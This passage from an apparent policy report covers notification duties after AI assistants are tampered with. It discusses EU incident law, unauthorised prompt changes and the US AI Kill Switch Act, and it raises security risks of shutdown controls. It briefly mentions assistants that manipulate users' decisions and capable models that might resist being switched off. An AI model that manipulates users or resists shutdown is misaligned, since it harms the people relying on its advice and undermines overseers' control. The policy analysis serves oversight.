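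A service that people use only through a website may also fall outside the Act. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires some cloud services and social networks to tell customers about significant incidents where appropriate. An incident is significant mainly if it causes severe disruption or considerable damage, and an assistant that quietly recommends the wrong product might cause neither in an obvious way.

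The hypothesis is therefore right about the United States and most of the laws examined here, but too strong for connected products in the EU. The scope of the EU exception depends on how regulators interpret "important functions". If they limit the term to functions such as logging in, the duty to notify users will not cover many altered assistants. If they include the instructions that govern an assistant's advice, the duty would be broad without any new legislation.

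### The case for a wider duty to tell users

People need different information after an assistant's behaviour has been changed than after a data leak. If a password leaks, the user needs to replace it. A user who has received manipulated advice needs to know the dates and subjects involved, because only they know whether they acted on it. They may still be able to cancel an order, see a doctor or correct a report before a client uses it. Repairing the assistant does not correct the decisions users have already made. Users are also unlikely to discover the problem themselves, given that most of Sabour's participants found the manipulative assistants helpful.

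A workable duty to notify users could apply when an unauthorised party changes a deployed system's instructions, weights, tools or stored memories, and the change could reasonably have affected what users decided or what the system did for them. The notice would give the period, the subjects affected and the decisions worth checking. An entry in a public log might be enough for a change that reached many people but could have done little harm. If the changed system were a financial assistant, its users would need individual messages.

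One objection to such notices is that they would cause alarm. A person told that their assistant "may have been compromised" might discard months of sound advice, and people who get many vague warnings will stop reading them. These are good reasons to require specific notices and exclude trivial changes, but weaker reasons to say nothing. Orchinik and Rand's general notice did not significantly reduce trust in AI, though news of an actual intrusion would probably worry people more.

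Cost is a more serious problem for small providers. To identify the affected users, a provider needs records of which version each one used, and working out which answers changed may take weeks. The Cyber Resilience Act offers a partial model. Very small and small companies must still report, but they are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. A provider that cannot identify the affected users could warn everyone who used the service during the affected period, which is cheaper but alarms more people.

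Publicising a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. The Act lets authorities delay passing a report to their counterparts in other countries for good security reasons, and they may share details of an unrepaired flaw only with those who need them. A notice to users could also describe what went wrong without explaining how the intruder got in. In the Instagram case, instructions were already circulating on Telegram by the time Meta found the flaw, so secrecy would have achieved little.

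Companies may also fear that a court will treat a notice as an admission. Under the Act, notifying authorities does not by itself increase liability, and a wider duty could give the same protection. Victims should still be able to use the underlying facts, and this protection would not stop them.

The hardest problem with requiring notice of unauthorised changes is establishing whether a change was unauthorised. Providers change prompts constantly and could avoid a notice by approving an embarrassing edit afterwards. They could also blame an unnamed employee for a change that management had ordered. Requiring notice of every significant change, whoever made it, would remove the incentive to misreport who approved it, but providers would then have to send many notices about ordinary product updates. It would be less burdensome to require providers to keep a tamper-resistant record of approvals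 and show it to a regulator on request. The regulator could then check whether a change like the one to Grok in May 2025 really bypassed the company's review.

### Proposals in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed federal reporting rules, but mainly for dangerous failures of advanced models. In late June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act that would make developers report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most capable models to report incidents and obtain reviews by independent organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

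That could weaken the duty to report as well as extend it. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, circulated a summary of a version that would let states keep stricter protections, but she had not published the text by 26 November.

Moran and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The idea has some support in both parties. In October, Brett Guthrie, a Republican, joined Lieu in backing a requirement that developers be able to stop dangerous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

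The bill would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing and which earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down these systems. They would also have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and preserve records for investigators. The department could then order a slowdown or a full stop. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

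Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argue that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. But the companies in this report's cases could generally stop the part causing harm. Meta disabled its recovery tool, and xAI paused Grok's replies in July 2025. They usually noticed the problem too late, which a shutdown switch would not prevent. Nor would a switch affect passwords already stolen or weights already copied to someone else's computers. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* also raises the possibility that capable models may resist being switched off.

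A shutdown control could attract intruders. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* describes the bill as requiring "a single access point" for stopping an AI system. Someone who seized that point could cut off every user at once, including any hospitals or banks that depended on the system, or threaten to do so for money. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about how even a lawful shutdown would affect businesses. An intruder might not need to break into the control if they could use a forged government order to trick the company's staff into shutting the system down.

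The objection is strong against one central switch but weaker against the general requirement. The official title of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) refers only to "a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology", which a company could divide among several controls. An intruder could also do less harm with a control that can only stop a system than with one that can rewrite its instructions. Companies could require two people to approve a shutdown, confirm government orders through a separate channel, and keep the control off their ordinary network. Each precaution would slow a genuine emergency stop, so the department's rules, which would be due within 90 days of enactment, would need to set an acceptable delay.
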